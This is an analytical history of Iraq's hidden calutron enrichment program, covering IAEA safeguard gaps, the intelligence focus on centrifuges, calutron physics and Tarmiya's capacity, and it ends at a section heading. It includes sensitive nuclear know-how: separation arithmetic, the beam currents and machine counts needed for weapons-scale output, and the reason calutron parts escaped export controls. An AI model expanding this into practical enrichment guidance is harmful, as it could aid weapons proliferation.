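# Iraq's hidden calutron program and the intelligence estimate that assumed centrifuges

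## Uranium enrichment, safeguards and the case in outline

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. It tried several methods but put most of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses machines called calutrons. American physicists built the first calutrons for the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb during World War II, and the United States dropped the method once another one worked. Jay Davis and David Kay served on the inspection teams that exposed the Iraqi program. Their *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) put its value at perhaps $5–10 billion and its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Western governments were meanwhile following Iraq's attempts to buy parts for gas centrifuges, a different kind of enrichment machine. British and American intelligence learned of the calutrons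 only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait.

### Why a uranium bomb needs enrichment

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is called low-enriched (LEU), and most power reactors use LEU of 3 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or above is called highly enriched (HEU), and bombs usually use HEU of about 90 percent.

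The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks nuclear material around the world, uses a measure called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a guide from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). About 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium contain that much, but an enrichment plant needs a good deal more because it can't extract all the uranium-235.

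Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, though this is not obvious from the percentages. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. This falls to 24 kilograms at 4 percent enrichment, 4 kilograms at 20 percent, and little more than 100 grams at 90 percent. Making bomb material is therefore far easier from low-enriched uranium than from natural uranium, and Iraq planned to take advantage of this by feeding its calutrons with slightly enriched material from other processes.

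Sorting is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, a history that draws mainly on the findings of UN inspectors, describes five methods, all of which Iraq tried:

- A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound at high speed, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones nearer the middle.
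- Gaseous diffusion pushes the same gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster.
- Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve into its own collector.
- Chemical enrichment exploits very small differences in how the two isotopes react.
- Laser separation uses light tuned so finely that it excites or ionizes only the uranium-235, which a reaction or a magnetic force can then pull out.

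One pass through a centrifuge or a diffusion barrier enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers link many units into a cascade. But centrifuges are small, and Davis and Kay judged that even a cascade of a thousand or more, enough for several bombs a year, is fairly easy to hide. Centrifuges were therefore an obvious concern in a country suspected of wanting a bomb.

A state can also make a bomb without enrichment by using plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Outsiders' first worry about Iraq was plutonium, because of Osirak, a reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad.

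### What Iraq had promised, and what inspectors checked

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts declared nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iraq and the Agency* (1973) sets out the terms, which took effect in February 1972. Iraq accepted safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which includes natural uranium and thorium as well as enriched uranium and plutonium. The IAEA had the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered all of it. The agreement did not ban enrichment and listed isotope separation plants among the types of facility it covered, so Iraq could have built one openly, under inspection.

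On paper the mandate covered everything, but the working procedures in the second half of the agreement were much narrower. Iraq reported its stocks, and inspectors audited the books against what they could measure. On a routine visit inspectors could enter only the "strategic points" that Iraq and the IAEA had agreed on beforehand, and they normally gave a day's or a week's notice. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes the result at Tuwaitha, where inspectors went twice a year to see two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were running calutrons and separating small amounts of plutonium.

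*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a later American study of how governments repaired the system, describes several further gaps. Safeguards did not begin until uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so Iraq could produce more than 100 tons of ore concentrate at a domestic plant without telling anyone. A government did not have to report a new nuclear facility until 180 days before nuclear material went in. Exporters did not have to tell the IAEA about sales of equipment, even equipment made specially for nuclear use.

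These gaps matter for judging who failed at what. Iraq clearly broke its agreement when it refined that ore into feed for enrichment and ran it through calutrons at Tarmiya, its main production site north of Baghdad. But at Ash Sharqat, where a duplicate of Tarmiya was still under construction, the 180-day notice period had not begun. Until it did, Iraq had no firm obligation to report even a complete enrichment plant.

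For such cases, the IAEA could request a special inspection, which might extend to places outside the agreed list. The procedure began with consultation, and access required Iraq's agreement. If Iraq refused, the dispute could go to arbitration, or the IAEA's Board of Governors could declare the matter "essential and urgent" and eventually report Iraq to the UN Security Council. The IAEA had never called a special inspection in Iraq or anywhere else. According to Davis and Kay, there is no record of any NPT member requesting one in Iraq or supplying data that would justify it.

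Part of the reason, Rosenthal and colleagues report, was that people came to see special inspections as a confrontational step that required the Director General to have a compelling case. The other part was close to circular, since a compelling case meant evidence about a particular place, and finding a hidden site usually takes intelligence capabilities that, as UNIDIR notes, the IAEA does not have. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that everyone tacitly relied on national intelligence services to come forward. The services did not, even in the year before the war, when governments were intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuge program. One possible excuse is that evidence about a purchase did not show where in Iraq the goods would go.

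### Who was watching

Several bodies outside Iraq held separate pieces of information. In London, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) gave ministers agreed assessments based on the work of the British agencies and their allies. In September 1990 it estimated how soon Iraq could have a bomb, assuming that Iraq was using only centrifuges. In Washington, the intelligence community, which includes the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, had reconnaissance satellites and the largest staff of analysts.

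Export licensing officials in the industrial countries compared companies' applications with a control list of goods that could serve a weapons program. The list included special steel for centrifuge rotors but, according to Davis and Kay, not the materials and machine tools for calutrons, so officials had no applications to examine for those sales.

The IAEA knew the declared buildings at Tuwaitha better than any of these, but it knew little else. Its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have turned down secret information if a government had offered any.

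*Resolution 687 (1991)*, which the UN Security Council passed on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and any nuclear material, component or factory that could be used to make a nuclear weapon. It provided for a Special Commission, soon known as UNSCOM, to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programs, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA with UNSCOM's help. Inspectors were to visit the sites Iraq declared and also "any additional locations" that UNSCOM chose, a power that routine safeguards had lacked. Governments now had more reason to pass on what they knew, since inspectors could act on a tip.

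### The case in outline

Iraqi officials told inspectors that the secret enrichment program was a response to the Israeli attack on Osirak. It remains unknown whether Iraq had meant to misuse that reactor. After the attack, Iraqi scientists developed calutrons at Tuwaitha while other teams worked on rival enrichment methods. The government then ordered a full-scale plant at Tarmiya and a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 calutrons, but only eight were running when the war began, none yet at full performance. At its design output, the plant would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of HEU a year. Davis and Kay count that as enough for one or two bombs; by the IAEA's more cautious measure, it is between half a significant quantity and a little over one. Iraq never came close to that output. In findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the IAEA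 later concluded that nothing indicated Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the war, but no one in the coalition knew what it was for. Within a few months, a defector, satellite photographs and a chase after a truck convoy revealed the calutrons.

The main dates are these:

- 1981: Israeli aircraft destroy Osirak.
- 1982: Work on calutrons begins at Tuwaitha.
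- 1987: Iraq hires a Yugoslav firm to build the Tarmiya plant, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.
- January 1990: Engineers start to install calutrons at Tarmiya, at a rate of about one a month.
- August 1990: Iraq invades Kuwait.
- January–February 1991: A US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait.
- April 1991: The Security Council passes Resolution 687. Iraq's first declaration, as NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* records, leaves out both calutron plants.
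- May 1991: The first inspection team visits Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, and during its stay an Iraqi engineer flees the country and describes a huge electromagnetic project.
- 7 July 1991: Iraq admits to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. Its foreign minister's covering letter, which the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes, still speaks of a "peaceful nuclear programme".
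- 18 July 1991: The IAEA's Board finds Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

Iraq's calutron program employed thousands of people and went unrecognised for nine years, possibly because attention was on centrifuges. Davis and Kay call the neglect of electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, and they blame the IAEA and independent experts as well as the national agencies. Tarmiya is the best evidence for their view, because outsiders had noticed the site but suspected centrifuges or, in Davis and Kay's account, possibly missiles. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, at least one government suspected the site before the war; Davis and Kay date the suspicion to the war itself. Even in May 1991, the first inspection team was briefed to look there for signs of centrifuge enrichment.

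A fixed idea about centrifuges could explain why analysts misidentified Tarmiya. It explains much less about Tuwaitha, where inspectors walked past the relevant buildings twice a year but had no right to enter them, or about why governments that knew of the centrifuge purchases did not tell the IAEA. Davis and Kay also mention politics: the United States leaned towards Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War, and the Osirak raid had left people at the IAEA annoyed with Israel. The centrifuge assumption was the main cause only if analysts who had kept calutrons in mind would have read the same purchases and photographs differently, and early enough to matter.

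## How a calutron separates uranium, and why experts had written it off

An analyst who took calutrons seriously in the 1980s would have contradicted about forty years of settled opinion. The United States built more than a thousand of them during World War II and closed nearly all of them soon afterwards, and no country had since chosen them as its main way of enriching uranium. That opinion had a sound basis in physics, which a few lines of arithmetic can show.

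### The process, step by step

A calutron is a very large mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. The physicist Henry Smyth explained the principle in 1945 in the US government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. A plant goes through five steps:

1. Ionize. The machine strips an electron from each uranium atom. This leaves an ion, an atom with a positive charge, which electric and magnetic fields can steer.
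2. Accelerate. A high voltage pulls the ions into a beam. They all gain practically the same energy, so the lighter uranium-235 ions move slightly faster but have slightly less momentum.
3. Bend. Inside a vacuum tank, a magnet turns the beam into a circular path. Ions with less momentum follow a tighter circle.
4. Collect. After half a turn, the two isotopes land in separate pockets.
5. Repeat. Workers stop the machine, recover the uranium, and put the enriched part through a second set of machines.

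The size of the circle follows from two equations. An ion of mass m and charge q that crosses a voltage V gains the energy qV, so ½mv² = qV, where v is its speed. A magnetic field B then pushes the ion sideways with a force qvB, and the ion follows the circle of radius r on which that force equals mv²/r. Eliminating v gives:

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

On the right-hand side only m differs between the isotopes, so the radius grows with the square root of the mass.

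A singly charged uranium-238 ion has a mass of 3.95 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms and a charge of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The larger wartime machines accelerated ions through about 35,000 volts and bent them along a path about 1.2 metres in radius. To find the field this requires, multiply twice the mass by the voltage, divide by the charge and take the square root, which is about 0.42. Dividing that by the radius gives about 0.35 tesla, several thousand times the Earth's field.

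The masses of the two isotopes differ by 3 parts in 238. The radius of an ion's path is proportional to the square root of its mass, so the radii differ by only half that proportion. After half a turn, an ion is a full diameter from where it started, so the gap between the landing points is twice the difference in radii. That gap is r × (mass difference / mass), or 1.2 metres × 3/238, which is 1.5 centimetres.

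That gap would be plenty if the beam were a thin line, but the ions leave in slightly different directions, so ions of the same mass land across a strip. The physicists Andre Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, in a 1995 paper collected in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, give the strip's width as r × α², where α is the angle, in radians, by which the beam fans out on either side. The strip has to be narrower than the gap, which in a simple uniform field means keeping α below about 6.4 degrees. A bigger machine does not help, because the strip and the gap both grow in proportion to r.

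Letting more ions through a calutron increases its output but makes the beam wider and more crowded, so more uranium-238 strays into the pocket meant for uranium-235. Gsponer and Hurni estimate that one pass at industrial currents yields only 10 to 20 percent uranium-235, so a plant needs the second set of machines. Two stages is still very few compared with a centrifuge or diffusion cascade.

### Why the output looked hopeless

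The difficulty with calutrons is that they process very little uranium. Each ion carries one unit of charge, so the current in the beam measures how many ions pass per second. One milliampere, a thousandth of an ampere, is about 6 × 10¹⁵ ions a second. Over a day of continuous running, that amounts to 0.2 grams of uranium, of which about 1.5 milligrams is uranium-235. Smyth's chapter on the method, *Electromagnetic Separation of Uranium Isotopes*, gives a consistent rule of thumb that one microampere, a thousandth of a milliampere, collects about one microgram of uranium-235 in a 16-hour day.

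At a current of one milliampere, a single machine would need about 45,000 years to collect the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, even if it caught every ion. Gsponer and Hurni treat one milliampere as the dividing line between laboratory instruments and production machines, and they put the practical limit at about 100 milliamperes. They calculate that a plant needs a total current of over 100 amperes to produce 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. That means at least 1,000 calutrons, plus about 300 more for the second stage.

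A calutron carries uranium one atom at a time in a beam, while other methods process it in bulk as a gas or a liquid. With natural uranium as feed, nearly every atom in the beam is uranium-238, and a one-milliampere beam carries 1.5 milligrams of uranium-235 a day. With feed enriched to 4 percent uranium-235, the same beam would carry 8.5 milligrams a day.

An even more basic objection before 1941 was that a dense beam should blow itself apart before the magnet could sort it, because positive ions repel one another. Physicists call this effect space charge. With the voltage and field in the example above, theory allowed only a very weak beam. Within that limit, a thousand machines would have taken more than five years to collect one kilogram of uranium-235. Partly for this reason, the Uranium Committee, which oversaw the early American research, ruled out the method for large-scale use. German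 and Japanese scientists dropped it during the war because they thought the problem couldn't be solved.

Ernest Lawrence of the University of California had seen beams of positive ions come out of his cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without dispersing. According to a history by Berkeley Lab, which grew out of his laboratory, Lawrence guessed that negative particles formed in the air were holding the beam together. He converted a cyclotron magnet to test the idea, and by December 1941 it was delivering five microamperes of uranium ions to the collector. His guess was right, because the beam knocks electrons off the traces of gas left in the tank, and these electrons collect in the beam and cancel its charge. The best wartime calutrons ran at about 400 times the theoretical limit on beam current.

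Experts had thus already dismissed electromagnetic separation once, based on a mistake about physics. The later dismissal was better founded because it followed a full-scale trial.

### Oak Ridge and after

In September 1942, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges looked feasible to American planners, but each would need hundreds of stages and neither had produced an appreciable amount of separated uranium. Plutonium was also uncertain, because nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction in a reactor. Lawrence's group had already separated milligrams of uranium electromagnetically. According to Smyth, the remaining questions were cost and time, and the method looked very expensive but certain and relatively quick. If one unit could separate 10 milligrams a day, a hundred million units could separate a ton. Using small units would also let engineers improve the design during construction and add capacity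 by building more.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved a production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on 5 November 1942. It eventually had 864 first-stage calutrons, which enriched uranium to about 15 percent, and 288 smaller ones for the second stage. About 22,000 people worked there at its peak. Copper was so scarce that the US Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the magnet coils.

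The plant was hard to run. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the first set of coils, and the manufacturer took four months to repair them. Insulators kept failing. On every run, most of the uranium missed the pockets and coated the inside of the machine, and workers had to recover it from there. Another plant enriched the feed from 0.7 to about 0.9 percent uranium-235 by thermal diffusion, a crude method that relies on temperature differences in a liquid. This small increase put roughly a quarter more uranium-235 into every beam. In the first half of 1945, the calutrons produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month, and they supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

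By then the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had begun producing enriched uranium more cheaply. The army started shutting down the calutrons in September 1945, and by the end of 1946 only a few were still running. Those were used for decades afterward to separate isotopes for medicine and research.

Britain, France and China also relied on diffusion for large-scale enrichment and used calutrons for smaller quantities of isotopes. Gsponer and Hurni relate that in 1949 the Soviet diffusion plant could enrich uranium to no more than 40 percent. Lev Artsimovich's group took that material and, in a month of round-the-clock work with experimental electromagnetic equipment, produced 400 grams at 92 to 98 percent. But once engineers had fixed the diffusion plant, at the end of 1950, the Soviet Union decided against a large electromagnetic one. The Soviet episode still shows that the electromagnetic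 method works well as a finishing step for uranium that another process has partly enriched.

The United States published a first series of research reports on its calutrons between 1949 and 1952, and more specialised ones from late 1955, during the "Atoms for Peace" campaign to share civilian nuclear technology. Gsponer and Hurni attribute this openness to a belief that no country would ever use calutrons to produce the quantities a weapon needs. There was also little to keep secret, because calutrons share their physics and most of their components with ordinary particle accelerators. From 1955, specialists met at international conferences on electromagnetic separation and published the proceedings. A July 1991 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, called electromagnetic separation the most completely described enrichment route in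 the scientific literature. Its author had a 1958 book that described the equipment in technical detail, listed what had given the wartime scientists most trouble and explained how to overcome it.

### What the word "obsolete" left out

The main argument against calutrons was their cost, and it was correct. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, gives a cost of $100–500 million, in 1992 dollars, for a centrifuge plant that makes 300 kilograms of HEU a year. A calutron plant making about 15 kilograms a year would cost at least $200 million, which is at least eight times as much per kilogram of yearly output. Part of the difference is due to size, because larger plants cost less per kilogram. But OTA thought that a country already familiar with centrifuges might be able to add 30 kilograms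 of yearly output for as little as $2–5 million, or substantially more if it had to work in secret.

Comparing prices is enough to choose between a centrifuge and a calutron only if the buyer can get either one. Modern centrifuge designs were secret and the critical parts needed an export licence, whereas calutron designs were available in libraries and the parts were not export-controlled. The American reasoning of 1942 still made sense for a government that had money and electricity to spare but could not be sure of getting centrifuges.

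Davis and Kay identify a second oversight, about engineering. A calutron works in batches, so its yearly output depends heavily on how long it stands idle between runs and how often it breaks down. If the machines run twice as much of the time, a plant needs half as many. Iraqi engineers added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing controls, which made the machines more precise and reliable and shortened the turnaround. Davis and Kay write that this raised the share of time in operation above 50 percent, and they consider the failure to allow for such gains an important reason intelligence agencies and outside experts misjudged the method.

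Their figure calls for some caution because they give no wartime running time for comparison, and one of the separators operating at Tarmiya achieved only 15 to 25 percent against a design value of 55. Still, the general point doesn't depend on Iraq's results. Electronic control and other supporting technology had changed greatly since 1945. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the vacuums and pumps that had seemed extreme at Oak Ridge were routine by 1991 in making semiconductors and optics.

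The separation process had improved much less. Gsponer and Hurni find no breakthrough after the war and see no room for one. Changes such as better-shaped magnetic fields each brought gains of only about a factor of two, but several such gains multiplied together made a substantial difference. An expert who followed only the physics could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

Calutrons had not necessarily become easy, although the Los Angeles Times article calls them easier to build and operate than any other enrichment process. Gsponer and Hurni describe a complicated and labour-intensive series of physical and chemical tasks, which computer control can lighten but not remove. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, a September 1991 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports no sign that Iraq would have escaped serious difficulties in moving from a pilot plant to large-scale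 production. The strongest case against the experts is therefore only that a determined state might reasonably try calutrons, whether or not it would succeed.

A few people had considered the possibility. The $200 million estimate for a small calutron plant comes from a paper by a specialist named Schuette in OTA's 1977 report on nuclear proliferation, an official American study published five years before Iraq began work on such a plant. Gsponer says that in a paper for the 1980 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he argued that technical advances had made electromagnetic separation a serious proliferation risk and mentioned Iraq by name.

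### What each kind of plant shows an outsider

The two methods also leave different traces. The table combines OTA's survey of these traces, Davis and Kay's measurements at Tarmiya, and Gsponer and Hurni's comparison of the methods.

| Sign | Calutron plant | Centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Very high; Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation on site | Comparatively low |
| Heat | Possibly detectable from a distance at a large plant, but only once it is running | Much fainter |
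| Iron | Huge electromagnets; one from the Tarmiya plant weighed over 50 tons | No large magnets, but thousands of small motor parts |
| Building size | Large; Tarmiya's main process building measured about 80 by 120 metres | Small; even a thousand or more machines are fairly easy to hide |
| Specialised imports | Iron, high-voltage power supplies and vacuum equipment, all uncontrolled and remarkable only in quantity | Special steel or carbon fibre for rotors, and machines to shape them, which were on control lists |

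A calutron plant is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, but many other heavy industries also need big halls, big transformers and a lot of iron. A satellite could easily photograph a calutron plant, but an analyst who did not know what one looked like would learn little from the photographs. Although a centrifuge plant is easy to overlook from the air, some of its imports have few other uses, and OTA adds that even a very small plant may give off sound or radio noise that can be detected nearby.

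Heat seems the most promising sign, because a plant that draws tens of megawatts must release nearly all of that power into air or water as heat. OTA suggested that the heat from an inefficient process might be detectable if the plant made perhaps ten bombs' worth of material a year. It thought the heat from Tarmiya might well have been observable too, even though the plant's planned output was much smaller. But OTA considered heat a poor way to identify an unknown site, because so many other activities produce it, and more useful for telling when a known plant starts up or shuts down.

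Timing further limits the value of infrared detection. After the discovery of the calutrons raised questions about the quality of American reconnaissance, *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* pointed out that the heat from a large calutron plant would become visible only once the plant was producing enriched uranium. This is a good defence of the infrared sensors, but it doesn't apply to the substation, transformers or main hall, which builders have to finish before the first beam can run.

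## How Iraq built its program, 1981 to 1991

### The choice of calutrons

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran Iraq's enrichment program, had worked for years with particle accelerators, which share most of their technology with calutrons. He trained in Britain, did research at Imperial College London and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and published twelve papers on accelerator experiments between 1967 and 1976. According to a newspaper article reprinted in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, he sent an engineer to CERN in 1979 to ask about the construction of an unusually large magnet. The physicist in charge of the magnet saw nothing odd in the questions because the answers were already published, and Iraq eventually chose a different design. But the visit suggests that Iraqi scientists were looking into calutrons two years before Israeli aircraft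 destroyed Osirak.

Jafar later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without it. Iraq had lost $750 million in hard currency and soon found that it could not buy another such reactor. Jafar had been in detention since January 1980, after writing to Saddam Hussein on behalf of an arrested colleague. Saddam released him in September 1981 and told him to develop a secret weapon program with Iraqi manpower. Jafar gave Davis and Kay a different reason for pursuing enrichment, saying that the money spent on it would also give the country industry and trained people that it could use for other things.

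*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that in the second half of 1981 the Iraqis ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged centrifuges too difficult. Albright had taken part in the inspections, and he drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists. The Iraqis favoured calutrons because the designs were published, the parts were not under export controls, and large, static machines suited inexperienced engineers better than parts that spin at high speed. Iraqi workshops could make the main equipment for the prototypes, and the feed material was fairly easy to produce and handle. Each calutron also works on its own, so a breakdown in one does not stop the rest.

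The Iraqis also knew that calutrons took a long time to develop, were expensive, needed many workers and wasted a great deal of uranium. Electricity was less of a worry than it would have been elsewhere because, as Davis and Kay point out, Iraq had cheap power and a large hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time.

At first, Iraq kept diffusion in a supporting role. The planners wanted several hundred stages to produce 4 to 5 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 3–4 percent, which the calutrons would then enrich further. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they gave this up partly because they could not have bought the supplies without attracting foreign attention. Albright adds that the process did not work. The team struggled to make the porous barrier, whose design is secret in the countries that have mastered it. Khidhir Hamza, who had led the theorists in the diffusion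 group, said the barrier clogged when the team tried to use it with uranium gas. Iraqi officials may have preferred to tell inspectors about their caution than about their failure, but the two explanations are compatible, because Iraq would have had to buy the parts it could not make.

Iraq then turned to chemical enrichment to supply the calutrons' feed, as Iraqi officials confirmed to the IAEA. According to the Wisconsin Project, the most promising scheme, which would have produced up to 5 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 to 8 percent, was still a conceptual design in late 1990.

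### From prototypes to a plant

Jafar's organisation, the Office of Studies and Development, opened in January 1982. It started with no more than several hundred staff, according to *Nuclear*, the 2004 findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraqi engineers called their machines "Baghdadtrons" and labelled each type with the radius of the beam's path in centimetres.

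The first machine, the R40, had a beam of only one milliampere and first separated uranium in January 1986. Three R100s and an R50 followed at Tuwaitha in 1987. Each ion source in the R100s produced a current of about 85 to 120 milliamperes. The four machines began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988.

Iraq signed the contract for the Tarmiya plant in April 1987, a year before the R100 prototypes had enriched anything. Albright worked out how the prototypes ran from monthly progress reports that inspectors seized in Baghdad in September 1991. In November 1990, one of their best months, the three R100s made 26 runs. A fault, such as a short circuit in the ion source, ended 12 of these before any collecting began. Over all of 1990, the R100s produced about as much as they would have by running at full current 15 percent of the time. The product averaged 7 percent uranium-235, below the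 design value of 12 percent.

These records weaken the claim, which Davis and Kay accept, that modern controls kept Iraq's machines running more than half the time. Iraqi officials gave an "availability" of 35 percent for the R100s, and inspectors at first took this to mean the share of time at full output. Albright found that the Iraqi engineers meant the share of each run during which the collector pockets were open, however weak the beam, and left out the time between runs. Davis and Kay's figure probably reflects the design value for Tarmiya, which no machine in the progress reports came near.

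The Tarmiya design called for 70 large R120 separators to enrich natural uranium to 18 percent, and 20 smaller R60s to enrich that product to 93 percent. Each R120 had four ion sources, with a combined design current of 600 milliamperes. A schedule from late 1988 or early 1989 called for engineers to install the first seven R120s by February 1990 and the last by February 1993. They had eight in place by September 1990. They had also started on a second line of 17 in July. Davis and Kay describe this line as in assembly when the war began, while Albright notes that none of its separators was yet installed. Work on the first five R60s began in November 1990, but Iraqi factories had not finished making all the major components. When the bombing started, Tarmiya therefore lacked the second stage of enrichment it needed to make bomb material.

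Tarmiya depended on other new plants. The Iraq Survey Group lists a factory near Mosul that produced uranium compounds for feed, and others that made vacuum chambers and high-voltage power supplies. At Tarmiya, the buildings for recovering enriched uranium from the machines were still unfinished in January 1991.

In late 1987 the government decided to build a copy of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it was meant to replace Tarmiya if that plant was put out of action, or to add to its output. Iraqis built Ash Sharqat without the foreign contractor, using the Tarmiya plans with small changes. Planners first intended to equip the two sites in alternating halves, so that they would start up at roughly the same time. In early 1990 they gave this up and put Tarmiya first. Ash Sharqat was isolated and short of housing,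 and Iraq could not train staff for two sites at once when Tarmiya was already understaffed. The buildings at Ash Sharqat were 80 to 90 percent complete and contained no separators when coalition aircraft bombed them.

### Staff and money

In the first year of inspections, Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq spent $5–10 billion on equipment and personnel for its whole nuclear program from 1981 to 1991. Albright, writing later and with more documents, says only that the five or more enrichment methods cost over $1 billion. Both figures can be right, because Albright's is a minimum and leaves out weapon design.

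The gap is harder to explain for Tarmiya alone, which cost $2–3 billion according to Davis and Kay's article. An Iraqi document lists about $110 million for the main construction contract and another $55 million for the chemical recovery buildings and the electricity supply. Neither sum includes the separators, which would have had to cost more than ten times as much as the buildings to make up the difference. An estimate in the billions is probably too high for the plant and may be too high for the whole program.

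Estimates of the workforce vary with who counts as a member of the program. Davis and Kay give the highest total, about 27,000. The Iraq Survey Group reported several thousand personnel in early 1991. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, while Albright thought only a few hundred people were key.

### Output and capacity

The published figures for what the calutrons produced, and for what Tarmiya could have produced, differ as follows.

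| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, total output | 640 g averaging 7.2 percent | Iraqi declaration, in Albright and the Wisconsin Project |
| Tarmiya, total output | 685 g averaging 4 percent | Iraqi declaration, in Albright |
| Tarmiya, total output | 685 g averaging 3 percent | Iraqi declaration, in the Wisconsin Project |
| Tarmiya, total output | About 600 g averaging 4 percent | Iraqi declaration, in Davis and Kay |
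| Tarmiya, yearly capacity | 12.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Iraqi planning study of 1987 |
| Tarmiya, yearly capacity | 12–15 kg of weapon-grade uranium | IAEA inspectors' first estimate |
| Tarmiya, yearly capacity | 15–30 kg of HEU above 90 percent | Davis and Kay |
| Tarmiya, yearly capacity with 2.5 percent feed | 27–50 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Various Iraqi estimates |

The differences in output are unimportant because, on any of these figures, Iraq's calutrons had collected a total of about 70 grams of uranium-235 by the time of the war, roughly 1/350 of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. The Iraq Survey Group's statement that Iraq was producing "micrograms of enriched uranium" at Tarmiya in early 1991 does not fit these figures and is probably an error. The IAEA spent years comparing Iraq's declarations with documents and equipment. In its consolidated report (United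 Nations, 1997), it found no important contradictions between Iraq's final account and the evidence.

Very little of this uranium was highly enriched. Iraq declared 7.3 grams above 20 percent, all of it made in 1989 by a single machine at Tuwaitha, the R50. The operators had sharpened the separation so much that hardly any material came through. Hamza says they did this to fend off growing criticism of Jafar, whose program was far behind schedule. Hamza is not always a reliable witness. He claimed that Iraq perfected its diffusion barrier in 1993, whereas the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a concerted effort to restart the program after 1991. But the production records support him here, because they show that highly enriched uranium was produced in a short burst and never again.

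The range of capacity figures matters more, because it runs from enough uranium for a bomb every two years to enough for one every year. In Albright's calculation for the design, an R120 collects 0.2 grams of uranium a day for each milliampere. With 600 milliamperes and collecting 55 percent of the time, it would collect about 2,000 grams a month, including about 14 grams of uranium-235 if the feed is natural uranium. Seventy machines would collect almost 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, enough for about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium if the second stage lost nothing.

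Estimates above 20 kilograms assume that the machines would have collected almost all the time. Iraqi officials gave this some support when they said that improvements would raise availability and output together, according to the IAEA's fourth inspection team, whose report the United Nations published in 1991. But even continuous collection would bring the total only to about 24 kilograms, so Iraq would also have needed stronger beams or enriched feed to reach the top of Davis and Kay's range. Jafar told Albright in 1996 that, once the plant had met its design values, he would have worked on ion sources, currents and collection efficiency rather than availability. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to what Iraq had designed. Albright thinks that without better performance Tarmiya might have made as little as a few kilograms a year.

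### The centrifuge program

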